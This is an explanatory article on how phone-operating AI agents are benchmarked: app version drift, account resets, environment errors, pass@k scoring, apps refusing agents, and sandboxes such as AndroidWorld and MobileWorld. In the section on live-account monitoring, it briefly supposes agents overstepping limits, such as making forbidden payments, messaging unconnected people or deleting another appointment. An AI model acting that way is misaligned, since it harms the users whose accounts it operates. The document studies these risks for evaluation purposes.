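Testers can re-judge a stored attempt as often as they like, but they can't repeat the attempt under the same conditions, because live apps change. If an agent completes the mouse task in March and fails it in May, the agent may have become worse. But the shop may also have moved its filter buttons, sold out of the cheapest mouse or kept the March mouse in the basket. Such changes are called drift, and they have four sources:

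- **New versions.** The app's owner releases updates that move, rename or remove buttons.
- **Server-side experiments and personalisation.** Two phones with the same version can show different screens, because the owner is trying out two designs on different users (an A/B test) or tailoring offers to each account.
- **Content.** Sellers change their prices, and people send new messages.
- **Traces of earlier runs.** An agent leaves behind saved addresses, search histories and full baskets.

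The table shows what changes in content and traces of earlier runs can do to a task in each kind of app.

| Kind of app | What has changed since the last run | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The cheapest suitable mouse has sold out, or another seller has cut its price | The task is still possible, but a different mouse is now correct |
| Email | The landlord has sent a newer message with no attachment | The agent can't forward the attachment from the latest message |
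| Travel | The date in the instruction has passed, or the hotel has no rooms left | The agent can't make the booking |
| File storage | The receipts folder from the last run is still there, with the PDFs in it | The agent finds the work already done |
| File storage, after many runs | The account has used up its storage quota | Uploads fail whatever the agent does |

Relative dates keep task instructions from expiring. One AndroidLens task, from Cao and colleagues, is to rent a car in Beijing for one day "tomorrow" and compare the prices in two travel apps, Fliggy and Meituan. The cheaper app may still change from one day to the next, so agents tested on different days may need to give different answers.

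Traces of earlier runs can also make a normally correct action wrong. In many social apps, the same button follows and unfollows a person. AndroidLens instructs its judge to fail an agent that, when asked to follow someone the account already follows, taps the button and unfollows them. Once one agent has followed the person, the next agent to use the account has to notice that there is nothing left to do.

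### What an update does

*Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the trajectories for 176 phone tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks kept the same trajectory. In the others, the update had added or removed steps, moved the entry point to a function, renamed a control or introduced a distracting detour. The team assembled the tasks to study this drift, so the unchanged share might be higher in a random sample.

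An agent that reads the screen may still complete a task after an app update changes its steps. Updates are a greater problem for anything testers wrote for the old version, such as the reference trajectories in offline tests. If Bilibili renamed the "Shuffle" button in MobileBench-OL's profile-picture task, the program that checks the task would fail every agent that did it correctly.

Updates also affect agents that store routes through an app and reuse them. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested such an agent on new versions of nine open-source apps from AndroidWorld. The agent succeeded in 47.7% of attempts without stored routes, 37.6% with routes recorded on the old version, and about 93% with routes recorded on the new version. When an update had broken a step, the agent still found something to tap 62.2% of the time, and it typically detected the problem three steps later. The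 study chose releases that changed a screen along a recorded route, so an average update would probably do less harm. Still, the choice of app version could decide whether an agent with stored routes beats one without them, since its lead of about 46 points on the version its routes were recorded on would become a 10-point deficit on the next.

*Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026) reports a smaller test of 27 tasks on commercial apps, using Instagram versions about five months apart and eBay versions about ten weeks apart. An agent with a stored map of the app did no better than one without it on either version. Since the map gave no advantage on the older versions, the test can't show whether an update would have removed one.

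### Fixing the version

On Android, each version of an app comes as an installation file, or APK, which testers can keep and install on every phone. Sui and colleagues control the APK versions for AndroidDaily and standardise the state of the accounts. Before each session, they also log in and load any content a task needs. MobileBench-OL lists the version of each of its 80 apps, so other testers can install the same versions.

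Even when the APK is held fixed, the app still loads its prices, advertisements and recommendations from the owner's servers, and the owner can switch a new design on or off through them. Sui and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as a snapshot of the time of testing. Simulated copies, such as those in *APPSim-Bench*, avoid this problem.

Even if testers could hold everything fixed, they would learn how an agent performs in only one version of the app. *OpenApps* (2025) tested agents on many variants of the same simulated apps, which differed in appearance and content. One model, Kimi-VL, had success rates from 4% to 63% depending on the variant. For several agents, the standard deviation of success was more than twice as large across variants as within a single variant. A score from a fixed version can therefore be highly repeatable and still poorly predict how the agent will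 do on a user's phone.

### Restoring the phone

Chen and colleagues run SPA-Bench on emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. A snapshot saves the emulated phone's installed apps, login details and local settings, and the testers load it at the start of each experiment cycle. The snapshot can't restore anything stored on a company's servers. If an agent adds a mouse to a shopping basket, it will still be there after the testers restore the phone. Someone therefore has to clean up the accounts by hand after each cycle, for example by unsubscribing from channels the agent joined.

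Chen and colleagues restore the emulator only after an agent has finished all its assigned tasks, so an early task can affect a later one. To prevent this, they vary the names used in related tasks, such as the name of a folder. That works for folders, but it can't stop a shopping app from basing its recommendations on earlier searches. They also check that the tasks are still possible before each set of experiments.

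Snapshots are less useful for apps that don't run well on emulators. Wu and colleagues use three physical phones for MobileBench-OL because, in their experience, emulators often crash or don't support logging in to commercial apps.

### Undoing what the agent did

MobileBench-OL's reset mechanism uses an agent to reverse the effects of earlier tasks. One task is to turn on "senior mode", a large-text display, in the shopping app Pinduoduo. The reset task gives detailed instructions for turning it off again, including where to find each button. Wu and colleagues sort their tasks into four groups according to what a reset requires:

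| Group | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Reset for one task | Turning on senior mode | Have an agent turn it off |
| Reset shared by an app | Searching for a share price in a news app | Have an agent clear the search history |
| No reset needed | Opening a news article | Nothing |
| Reset impossible | Marking all messages as read | Widen the conditions for success |

After each round of testing, the agent carries out 255 reset tasks. When Wu and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5 do them and people check the results, about 14 failed, by the published percentages. The next round therefore starts with a few accounts or settings in the wrong state unless someone corrects them. Resets happen only between rounds, so a product from one shopping task can still be in the basket when the next task starts. None of the resets are for the benchmark's long tasks, such as following four authors.

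When a task can't be reset, accepting more than one outcome as a pass keeps it usable but can make it easier. In a daily sign-in task, for example, the agent passes if it either taps "Sign In" or reaches a screen that says "Signed in today". After one agent signs in, the next one tested that day only has to find that screen.

### Leaving out tasks that need a history

The Alibaba team left tasks that need a particular past order, basket or bank card out of MobileWorld-Real, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. This spares testers much of the setup, such as recreating a purchase before every attempt. The remaining tasks still run on live accounts with changing content.

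This rule excludes much of what people do in shopping and travel apps after they have paid. Returning a parcel, asking for a refund and changing the date of a train journey all require an existing order. So does repeating an old coffee order, which Gemini managed in Singh's trial. A tester could include such tasks by placing a new order before each run, but that would cost money and sometimes take days, because a parcel has to arrive before it can be returned.

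These tasks also require different abilities than the mouse task does. The agent has to find the right record among similar ones, and a mistake can cancel a booking the user wanted to keep. Qwen-UI-Agent's 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a refund.

### When the screen moves before the tap

An app can also change while the agent is deciding what to do. Sui and colleagues describe an agent that had found the right cinema in a list and chosen the correct point to tap. Before the tap reached the phone, the app inserted an AI-generated answer above the list, which pushed the cinema down the screen. The tap opened the wrong page, and the agent needed more steps to get back.

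Slower models leave more time for this to happen. On AndroidDaily, Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 30.0 seconds per step, Gemini 3 Flash 14.7, UI-TARS-1.5 7.0 and Step-GUI-30A3 2.0. Sui and colleagues identify slowness as the main weakness of the leading general models, partly because it leads to misplaced taps and partly because long tasks often exceed the 40-minute limit. But the fastest of the 12 models, Step-GUI-30A3, completed only 29.7% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0%.

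For proprietary models, the time per step includes sending the screenshot to the developer's servers and getting a reply. The same model could therefore do worse when those servers are busy, even if the app hasn't changed. A test rig could reduce misplaced taps by taking another screenshot just before each tap and checking that the target is still there. Sui and colleagues suggest a check of this kind that wouldn't require running the full model again.

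### Disturbances on purpose

Testers can't schedule real pop-ups, so MobileBench-OL repeats its 310 popular-app tasks with artificial disturbances, which have a 20% chance of occurring at every step. There are four kinds:

- **Repeated action.** The program performs the agent's action twice, and the agent has to go back if it has moved too far.
- **Missing action.** The program doesn't pass the action to the phone, and the agent has to try again.
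- **Delay.** The agent sees a loading page and should wait. If it does anything else, its action takes effect on the real page, which it can't see.
- **Pop-up.** The agent sees a stored image of an advertisement, login request or similar interruption until it taps the correct button to close it.

The published percentages fit a design in which each task has only one kind of disturbance, with 76 to 79 tasks for each kind.

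| Tasks completed (%) | Undisturbed | Disturbed, all kinds | Repeated action | Missing action | Delay | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.2 | 46.1 | 37.7 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 46.5 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 |
| M3A | 40.7 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
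| T3A | 21.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Pop-ups were the most harmful disturbance overall. Many agents couldn't find the close button and got stuck or gave up. Disturbances also affected some agents much more than others. M3A led Qwen2.5-VL-7B by nine points on the undisturbed tasks but trailed it by more than 14 on the disturbed ones. Two agents tested in the same app could therefore switch ranks because the app showed more pop-ups that week.

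The artificial pop-ups are harsher than many real ones, which a user can often dismiss with the back button. But an agent that completes a task in six steps has a 26% chance of encountering no disturbance, so the overall scores understate the effect of a disturbance when one occurs.

### How quickly scores and tasks go out of date

Few researchers have repeated a live phone test after an interval to measure how much scores change. Wu and colleagues tested agents on the latest versions of their apps two months after building MobileBench-OL and found that performance changed by no more than 5%. Some of that could be ordinary variation between runs. A change of that size matters little for a single score, but it could reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores, such as UI-TARS-7B and Mobile-Agent-v2 on the undisturbed tasks.

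More evidence comes from live websites, but it is only a rough guide to phone apps, because testers can't fix the version of a website as they can with an APK. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of website tasks, while building a live test called Online-Mind2Web. They found 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory. The share that agents could no longer complete must be lower, because some of the 47% could still be completed by a different route.

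*WebCanvas* (2024) found that 96 of 780 tasks selected from the same collection, about one in eight, had expired, even though the selection excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. Removing dates from instructions therefore prevents only some tasks from expiring.

Testers also disagree about which tasks have expired. WebVoyager is a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, but its creators have not actively maintained it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the makers of the agent Browser Use left out 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. The makers of another agent, Skyvern, rewrote tasks in ways that made them easier. One task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and their version accepted 4.5 stars.

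Decisions to exclude tasks can last for years. *RMSWeb* (2026) uses a set based on Browser Use's selection. It also leaves out 55 tasks, the same number as Browser Use, and describes them as outdated and not fixable by changing their dates. An agent that completed 70% of the remaining 588 tasks would score 64% on the full set if it failed all 55. Readers can't tell which score is fairer without knowing how many of the 55 were really impossible.

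Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, which keeps the number of tasks constant but relies on someone's judgement of difficulty. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for its own web benchmark, KNOWS. The team will regularly check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, publish every change as a new version and archive the old ones. Readers can then see which tasks a score refers to, although the archive doesn't preserve the websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* recommends removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier scores, which testers can do only if they have kept the result of every task.

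### Testing all the agents in the same period

Testers can't stop live apps from changing, so they often run all the agents within the same period. A change such as a shopping app removing its rating filter then affects every agent. Sui and colleagues consider comparisons meaningful when the agents are run this way. If the only aim is to compare two agents, Wu and colleagues recommend installing the latest app versions and testing both at the same time.

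At the limit of 40 minutes per attempt, AndroidDaily's 350 tasks could occupy one phone for almost ten days per agent, though most attempts end sooner. In that time, the price of the cheapest mouse may change repeatedly. Testers can reduce this problem by having every agent do the mouse task within about an hour before moving on to the next task.

Accounts are harder to equalise. If the agents share one, each starts with the search history and anything else left by the agents before it. If they have separate accounts, the shop may show them different offers or put them in different A/B tests. Testers can rotate the agents among the accounts and vary their order so that no agent always has the same advantage, but these differences average out only over repeated runs.

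Testing agents at the same time also doesn't make their scores comparable with older ones. To compare scores across two periods, testers have to rerun at least one earlier agent. Suppose an agent scored 60% in March and 48% in June, while a new agent scores 58% in June. The new agent is ahead under June's conditions, but a leaderboard that mixed the two months would place it behind. Subtracting the same 12 points from other agents' March scores would be unreliable, because an update or a run of pop-ups can lower one agent's score much more than another's. Testers also can't rerun an older agent if the developer has withdrawn its model.

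## Which failures count against the agent, and what may it do on a real account?

Even when testers run all the agents in the same week, a phone can lose its connection during one agent's attempt but not another's. If that happens in the mouse task, the basket stays empty even though the agent may have done nothing wrong. Testers call this an environment error, and they have to decide whether it counts against the agent. This is harder when a capable agent could have coped with the problem.

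| Cause | What happens in the mouse task | What a capable agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A puzzle covers the search results | Hand control to the user, then continue |
| Expired login | The basket page asks for a password | Ask the user to log in |
| Network fault | The results never load | Wait, then reload the page |
| Crash | The app closes or the phone freezes | Reopen the app; nothing if the phone has frozen |
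| Refusal of automated use | The app logs the account out | Tell the user that it can't do the task |

### Routing around faulty phones

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a test setup for MobileWorld-Real that keeps many faults from affecting the score. Before each attempt, a scheduling program reserves a phone, an account and a display that appear to be working. If something breaks during the attempt, the program moves the task to another phone.

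AutoJudge then labels each attempt, and the success rate excludes those labelled as environment errors. This is the least reliable of its three labels. In its validation sample, people found 29 environment errors. AutoJudge labelled 19 of them correctly, nine as agent failures and one as a pass. It also labelled as environment errors five attempts that people considered agent failures and one they considered a success, so only 76.0% of its environment-error labels were correct, compared with 96.2% of its passes. The Alibaba team explains that a wrong action and an environment fault can look similar on the screen. A blank page, for example, could mean that the network failed or that the agent didn't wait.

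### Two success rates from the same attempts

Suppose an agent makes 400 attempts, of which 300 pass, 60 fail and 40 end in environment errors.

Errors counted as failures: 300 / 400 = 75.0%

Errors excluded: 300 / (300 + 60) = 83.3%

If the testers could repeat the 40 attempts without faults, the score would be between 75.0% (if all 40 failed) and 85.0% (if all 40 passed). Excluding them amounts to assuming that the agent would have completed about 33 of the 40, the same rate as in the other attempts.

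Excluding attempts that end in a fault often slightly overstates an agent's success rate, because long tasks are harder and also leave more time for something to break. Suppose half the tasks take ten steps and half take 40, and the agent would complete 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones if nothing broke. Its success rate would be 75%. If every step also had a 1% chance of a fault that ends the attempt, faults would end about 10% of the short attempts and 33% of the long ones. Excluding those attempts gives a success rate of 77.2%, and counting them as failures gives 60.8%. The first figure is much closer to the agent's ability, but the second is the rate a user with an equally unreliable phone would experience.

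Exclusion can also mean that agents are scored on different tasks, which seems to have happened in MobileWorld-Real. Seven of its 12 published scores, including Seed 2.1 Pro's 88.7%, don't match any whole number of successes out of 409. By contrast, ten of AndroidDaily's 12 scores match whole numbers out of 350, so Sui and colleagues probably counted nearly every attempt.

Counting errors as failures could change the top of the MobileWorld-Real ranking, where Qwen-UI-Agent leads Seed 2.1 Pro by 3.5 points. Qwen-UI-Agent would lose that lead if it had about 16 more errors than Seed, but the table of scores doesn't give the error counts.

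### Did the agent cause the error?

A developer who wants to know whether a model makes good decisions has reason to exclude runs in which the phone froze, because the model's decisions didn't cause those failures. But a user who asked the agent to add a mouse to a shopping basket still doesn't have it there, and won't care much what caused the failure.

Some environment errors may also result from the agent's own behaviour. In December 2025, owners of the Nubia M153, the prototype phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, reported that WeChat logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) says the app displayed a warning about an abnormal login environment. A judge given only the login page might exclude such an attempt as an environment error, even though the app would have worked normally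 for a person.

Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports WeChat's explanation that it had taken no specific action and that the assistant may have triggered existing security controls. It also reports that in September 2026 the game Honor of Kings forcibly logged out users of the newer NaviX Ultra. ByteDance's team said the assistant had not operated the game, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If that account is right, an app may react to the software installed on a phone before the agent does anything.

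Testers can look for errors that an agent provokes by comparing agents on the same tasks, phones and accounts. If one agent meets 40 CAPTCHAs in 400 attempts and another meets ten, the difference is probably not due to chance. The first agent may be tapping too regularly or repeating searches too often. Testers should publish the number of passes, failures and environment errors for each agent, so that readers can calculate the success rate with or without environment errors. They should also count refusals by apps separately, because retrying can fix a dropped connection but not a refusal.

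### Three attempts instead of one

Another remedy is to give the agent several attempts and count the task as complete if any of them succeeds. StepFun did this in the AndroidWorld sandbox, where emulators crashed and ADB connections were unstable. Step-GUI-8B completed 67.7% of the tasks with one attempt each (pass@1) and 80.2% with up to three (pass@3).

Faults alone could explain the rise. Suppose the agent can do a share s of the tasks every time and the rest never, and a fault ruins any attempt with probability e. Then:

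pass@1 = s(1 − e)

pass@3 = s(1 − e³)

The two scores give s = 80.5% and e = 16%. The same e also fits the smaller Step-GUI-4B, whose score rose from 63.9% to 75.8%. We would expect this if the test environment caused the lower scores, though a 16% fault rate is high.

Luck can produce the same pattern. An agent that can't read star ratings might pick at random from three computer mice, only one of which is right. It would succeed in 33.3% of single attempts, but its pass@3 would be 1 − (2/3)³, or 70.4%. The two published scores aren't enough to tell how much of Step-GUI-8B's gain came from avoiding faults and how much from lucky choices.

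The extra attempts also raised Step-GUI-8B's rank in StepFun's comparison. Its 80.2% tied for first with MobileRL-9B. With 67.7%, it would have ranked behind UI-TARS-2 and Mobile-Agent-v3 (both 73.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (69.7%).

On a real account, a successful third attempt doesn't undo the first two. The agent may already have forwarded the landlord's attachment to two wrong people, yet pass@3 counts the task as a success. Testers can avoid giving credit for such a task by repeating an attempt only after an environment error, up to a limit they set in advance. The guessing agent would then stay at 33.3%. To measure reliability, they can count only the tasks an agent completes in all three attempts, which would give the guessing agent a score of 3.7%.

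Sui and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task because an attempt on a physical phone can take up to 40 minutes, so they had no estimate of how much the scores would vary between runs.

### Running out of steps or time

AndroidDaily ends an attempt after 60 steps or 40 minutes, whichever comes first. Sui and colleagues say Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the faster Gemini 3 Flash because of timeouts on long tasks.

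| Tasks completed (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two constraints | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Three or more constraints | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| One app at most | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Two or more apps | 41.9 | 59.5 |
| All tasks | 58.6 | 62.0 |

The pattern fits their explanation, since Pro was ahead on tasks with few constraints and far behind on those that needed several apps. But a limit of 60 steps and 40 minutes allows 40 seconds per step, and Pro averaged only 30.0, so it would normally have reached the step limit first. The attempts that ran out of time must have been unusually slow, perhaps because the model had a long history to process or its servers were busy. A few reruns without the time limit would show how many of these tasks Pro could finish.

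A time limit makes sense when testing a product, because few people would wait 40 minutes for an agent to add a mouse to a shopping basket. But when testing a model's decisions, a time limit makes the score depend partly on the speed of the developer's servers. Testers should therefore report timeouts separately from wrong results.

Raising the step limit may not help much. When Alibaba's team raised it from 50 to 100 in MobileWorld, a sandbox benchmark, Qwen-UI-Agent's success rate rose from 82.1% to 85.5%. The agent completed four more of the 117 tasks and still failed 17. On a real account, a higher limit also gives an agent that has made a mistake more time to change things it shouldn't.

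### Who watches, and who answers questions

Sui and colleagues run AndroidDaily on their own accounts, which they use only for research, so no member of the public can lose money or private data. A person monitors every attempt and may step in if the screen turns off or the system interrupts, but may not influence the agent's decisions. The monitor can also stop an agent that is about to do something forbidden, such as making a final payment or messaging someone unconnected with the test. An attempt stopped for that reason should count as a failure, because excluding it as an interruption would hide the mistake that a user would most want to know about.

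MobileWorld-Real also tests whether an agent asks for help when it should. Some instructions leave out a necessary fact, as the mouse task would if the user forgot to give an address. The agent must then ask the User Agent, a component that supplies the answer. The User Agent can also confirm a payment or an action that involves sensitive data, or pass control to a person for a CAPTCHA. Afterwards the agent continues from the new screen.

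Such help makes the test more realistic but complicates the scoring. An agent that hands a CAPTCHA to the user and later picks the wrong mouse has failed, while a run in which the agent gives up at the CAPTCHA may be recorded as an environment error and left out of its success rate. An agent can also ask so many questions that the user would have been quicker without it. Reporting the number of questions and handovers per task would help readers detect both problems.

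### What nobody tests on a live account

Stopping before an irreversible action protects the testers, but the test then leaves out the part of the task where mistakes do the most harm. The table lists a reasonable stopping point for each kind of app and what a test that stops there can't measure.

| Kind of app | Where a careful test stops | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The basket or checkout page | Paying once, with the right card; handling a declined payment |
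| Email | A message to an address the testers own | Choosing the right person from a user's real contacts |
| Travel | The page before payment | Buying a non-refundable ticket in the right name; cancelling the right booking |
| File storage | Files made for the test | Permanently deleting or sharing a user's private files |
| Banking | The confirmation page | Sending money to the right account |

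If the shop's payment page freezes after the agent taps "Pay now", the agent must check whether the payment went through before it tries again, or the user may pay twice. A test that stops at the basket can't show whether the agent would make this check.

Some products also avoid making payments for now. Gemini left payment to the user in Singh's trial, and The Straits Times reports that ByteDance switched off its first phone agent in some situations, including those that involved payments. Scores from tests that stop before payment are fairly relevant to such products, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has permission to pay. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, has also asked who is accountable when an agent acts without the user's explicit approval and makes a mistake.

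### Apps that refuse phone agents

After the conflicts over its prototype, ByteDance began asking app owners first. It launched a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone operation only as a beta feature, as Ma (2026) reported in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. It also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers bar the agent completely or forbid only certain operations, such as taking screenshots, simulating touches or changing content, according to 罗 (2026) in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*.

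The agent did not use other companies' apps during a 30-day notice period. After that, ByteDance planned to give it access, in stages according to risk, to apps whose developers hadn't refused (杨, 2026, *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*).

By the evening of 14 October, developers had refused to let the Doubao phone's agent operate 155 apps. The news site 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) counts 66 connected with Tencent, including WeChat, and 23 connected with Alibaba, including the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the map app Amap. The shopping app Pinduoduo, the social network RedNote and several banks also refused. Users can still operate all these apps by hand. The list changes weekly, and developers can refuse at any time.

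JD.com and the travel company Ctrip were not on the list, according to 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026). So as of mid-October, a Doubao phone might be able to do the mouse task in JD.com's app, but not in Taobao or Pinduoduo. According to the same article, the rival STEPX Neo avoids the conflict by using only the interfaces that app owners provide, without reading screens or simulating taps. The owners therefore decide what it can do. Meituan, for instance, opened its errand service to the phone but not its food delivery.

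App owners haven't published their reasons for refusing. Plausible reasons include security, liability for mistaken payments, and competition. 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026) points out that Tencent and Alibaba are both building their own AI services that connect to other companies' apps.

Resistance has also grown outside China. In November 2026, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by AI agents by default on iPhones and Android phones. Users can turn the protection off (SC Media, *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages*, 2026), and Signal acknowledges that it can't block every method of access (International Business Times, *Signal Blocks Screenshots by Default to Stop Siri and Gemini AI Agents*, 2026). Amazon, Walmart and financial institutions are also putting up barriers to unauthorised agents, according to the SC Media article. Large US banks have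 warned customers about other companies' agents (Gil, *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own*, 2026).

### What refusals do to a benchmark

The Doubao list applies to one assistant on two models of phone, so it doesn't stop a researcher from connecting another phone over ADB and opening WeChat. The app's security controls might, and its terms of service may also forbid it. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) reports that Tencent's games, for example, don't allow unauthorised third-party software. Sui and colleagues encourage anyone extending AndroidDaily to new apps to comply with the applicable terms.

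A benchmark can therefore show that an agent is able to use an app even when its users are not allowed to let it do so. RedNote appears in 30 of AndroidDaily's 350 tasks, and Alibaba's team demonstrates its agent on a task that ends in the same app. On a Doubao phone, no agent could currently complete those 30 tasks, however good it was. If the testers excluded them as environment errors, the score would not reflect a restriction that the phone's owner would soon notice.

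Leaving such apps out from the start, as Yang and colleagues did for ProBench, may favour companies that own popular apps. Alibaba can give its own agent permission to use Taobao, while a university or a competitor needs Alibaba to tolerate theirs.

Testers can sometimes remove the obstacle. For example, they could turn off Signal's screenshot protection on a test account and measure how well an agent finds a message. But the result would apply only to users who had also turned it off.

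## How do sandboxed benchmarks check success, and do they rank agents as live apps do?

In a sandbox, the testers run the apps themselves, so no app owner can refuse an agent. But the apps are usually not the ones people have on their phones, so an agent that scores well in a sandbox may not do as well on live apps.

### How AndroidWorld runs a task

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes the most widely used phone sandbox, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps. The Google team chose open-source apps and Android's own system apps, such as Settings and Contacts. None needs a login, and all can store their data on the phone, where a program can read it through ADB. This rules out most shopping, travel and cloud storage apps, which keep their data on a company's servers.

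Each attempt has five stages:

1. A random number generator fills the blanks in a task template. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same details.
2. A program prepares an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed app versions. It sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 and loads any data the task needs.
3. The agent works through the screen, usually with a limit of twice the number of steps a person needed.
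4. A second program checks the result.
5. A teardown program cleans up after the task.

One template is an instruction to create a calendar event, with the date, hour, title, description and length left blank. Suppose the generator fills in the blanks with 20 October 2023, 14:00, "Dentist", "Bring the X-rays" and 45 minutes. The calendar app stores each event as a row in a database on the phone, and a single call, `event_exists(event)`, checks for a row with those values.

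| Field | Required value | A mistake the check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 October 2023, 14:00 | The agent chose 2:00 in the morning |
| End | 20 October 2023, 14:45 | The agent kept the app's default length |
| Title | Dentist | The agent typed the title in the wrong field |
| Description | Bring the X-rays | The keyboard dropped part of the text |

The agent can reach this result by any route. If it fills in the form correctly but never saves it, the database has no new row and the attempt fails. Some VLM judges, by contrast, accepted a note that the agent had typed but not saved. A program that looks only for the new event would still pass an agent that also deleted another appointment. For apps with this kind of database, Rawles and colleagues wrote checks for both new and deleted rows, which can catch some of this damage.

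Some checks read the screen instead. For a task that sets a timer without starting it, the program looks for the requested time in the accessibility tree. An agent can earn half credit on a two-part task, for example if it turns on Wi-Fi but doesn't open the requested app.

The random details affect the score. With three seeds, the team's agent M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. In a test with 20 attempts per task, M3A never completed some tasks with one seed but completed them fairly often when the details varied. When the team switched to a Pixel 5 with Android 12, M3A scored 28.4%, within the range for the three seeds.

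### Where the scores stand in late 2026

M3A's best result in the original paper was 30.6%, compared with 80.0% for people. In February 2026, Minitap's mobile-use system became the first to complete all 116 tasks. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) explain that it divides the work among six specialised agents. An earlier, single-agent version had failed 42 tasks, 12 of them because text hadn't reached the field correctly. After typing, the new version compares the field's contents with the intended text.

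Single models score lower. The best in Favreau and colleagues' comparison, AutoGLM-Mobile, reached 80.2%. In September 2026, the company H reported 85.1% for its model Holo4-27B, averaged over two to four runs, according to *AndroidWorld*, a web page where LLM Reference collects scores.

AndroidWorld can therefore no longer separate the best systems. The perfect score is also weaker evidence of how well Minitap would do on other tasks, because its developers studied their failures on these 116 tasks and built a fix for each type of failure. AndroidWorld also separated weaker models poorly. Five models that scored between 63.7% and 66.3% on it scored between 4.5% and 20.9% on its successor, MobileWorld.

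### What MobileWorld added

MobileWorld, from a team led by Alibaba, has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 116 of the tasks require only ordinary use of the phone. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and that 62.2% involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld.

Another 45 tasks require the agent to ask the user a question. One instruction is to email "Hello" to Kevin, whose email address is nowhere on the phone. The task writers start with a complete instruction, remove a necessary fact and check that the agent can't find it on the device. GPT-4.1 plays the user and is given the missing fact, with instructions not to help with anything else.

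The remaining 40 tasks combine the phone with outside tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to other programs. In one task, the agent uses a tool to fetch a document from the code-sharing site GitHub, then sends a summary of it in a chat app.

The two new task types explain part of the fall in scores. Most of the single models that Kong and colleagues tested scored below 10% on the tasks with questions and near zero on those with tools. A model that failed every task of both types could score no higher than 58%, however well it used the apps.

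To include chat and shopping, the team needed to read data stored on the apps' servers, so they used open-source apps and ran the servers themselves: Mattermost in place of Slack, Mastodon in place of X, and Mall4Uni for shopping. A snapshot restores the phone before each task, and a program checks the result in one of four ways.

| Check | Tasks | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Server database | 95 | Looks for the expected change, such as a new chat message |
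| Storage on the phone | 74 | Reads an app's local files through ADB |
| Text answer | 22 | Compares the agent's answer with the correct one |
| Callback | 10 | Reads a record that a modified app makes of what happened in it |

In a self-hosted shop, a tester could use two database queries to check the mouse task, one to list the contents of the basket and one to find the cheapest suitable mouse. The agent could also pay, since no real money would be spent.

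But the servers are difficult to run. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) used only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks. The Meta team had no credentials for the outside services behind the 40 tool tasks, and the Mattermost and Mastodon servers, which 57 other tasks needed, were unstable on its machines. It also excluded eight shopping tasks that failed in every run because the callback returned no data. Some of the remaining tasks needed the live web. D'Oro and colleagues still rate MobileWorld as fully self-contained, which is hard to reconcile with its reliance on outside services and the live web.

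### Tasks that start from what users want

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VenusBench-Mobile* that most test sets start from an app's functions, whereas users start from a need. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, wrote 149 tasks in ten categories for 27 open-source apps, including all 20 from AndroidWorld. In one task, the user asks whether a note-taking app can create and compile a LaTeX document, so the agent has to explore the app and report back. In another, the user asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four, and the agent should ask what the user meant. In other tasks, the user changes their mind halfway through or receives a phone call while the agent is working.

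Leading agents scored about 50 points lower than on AndroidWorld. Most of the apps are the same, so the drop must come mainly from the tasks.

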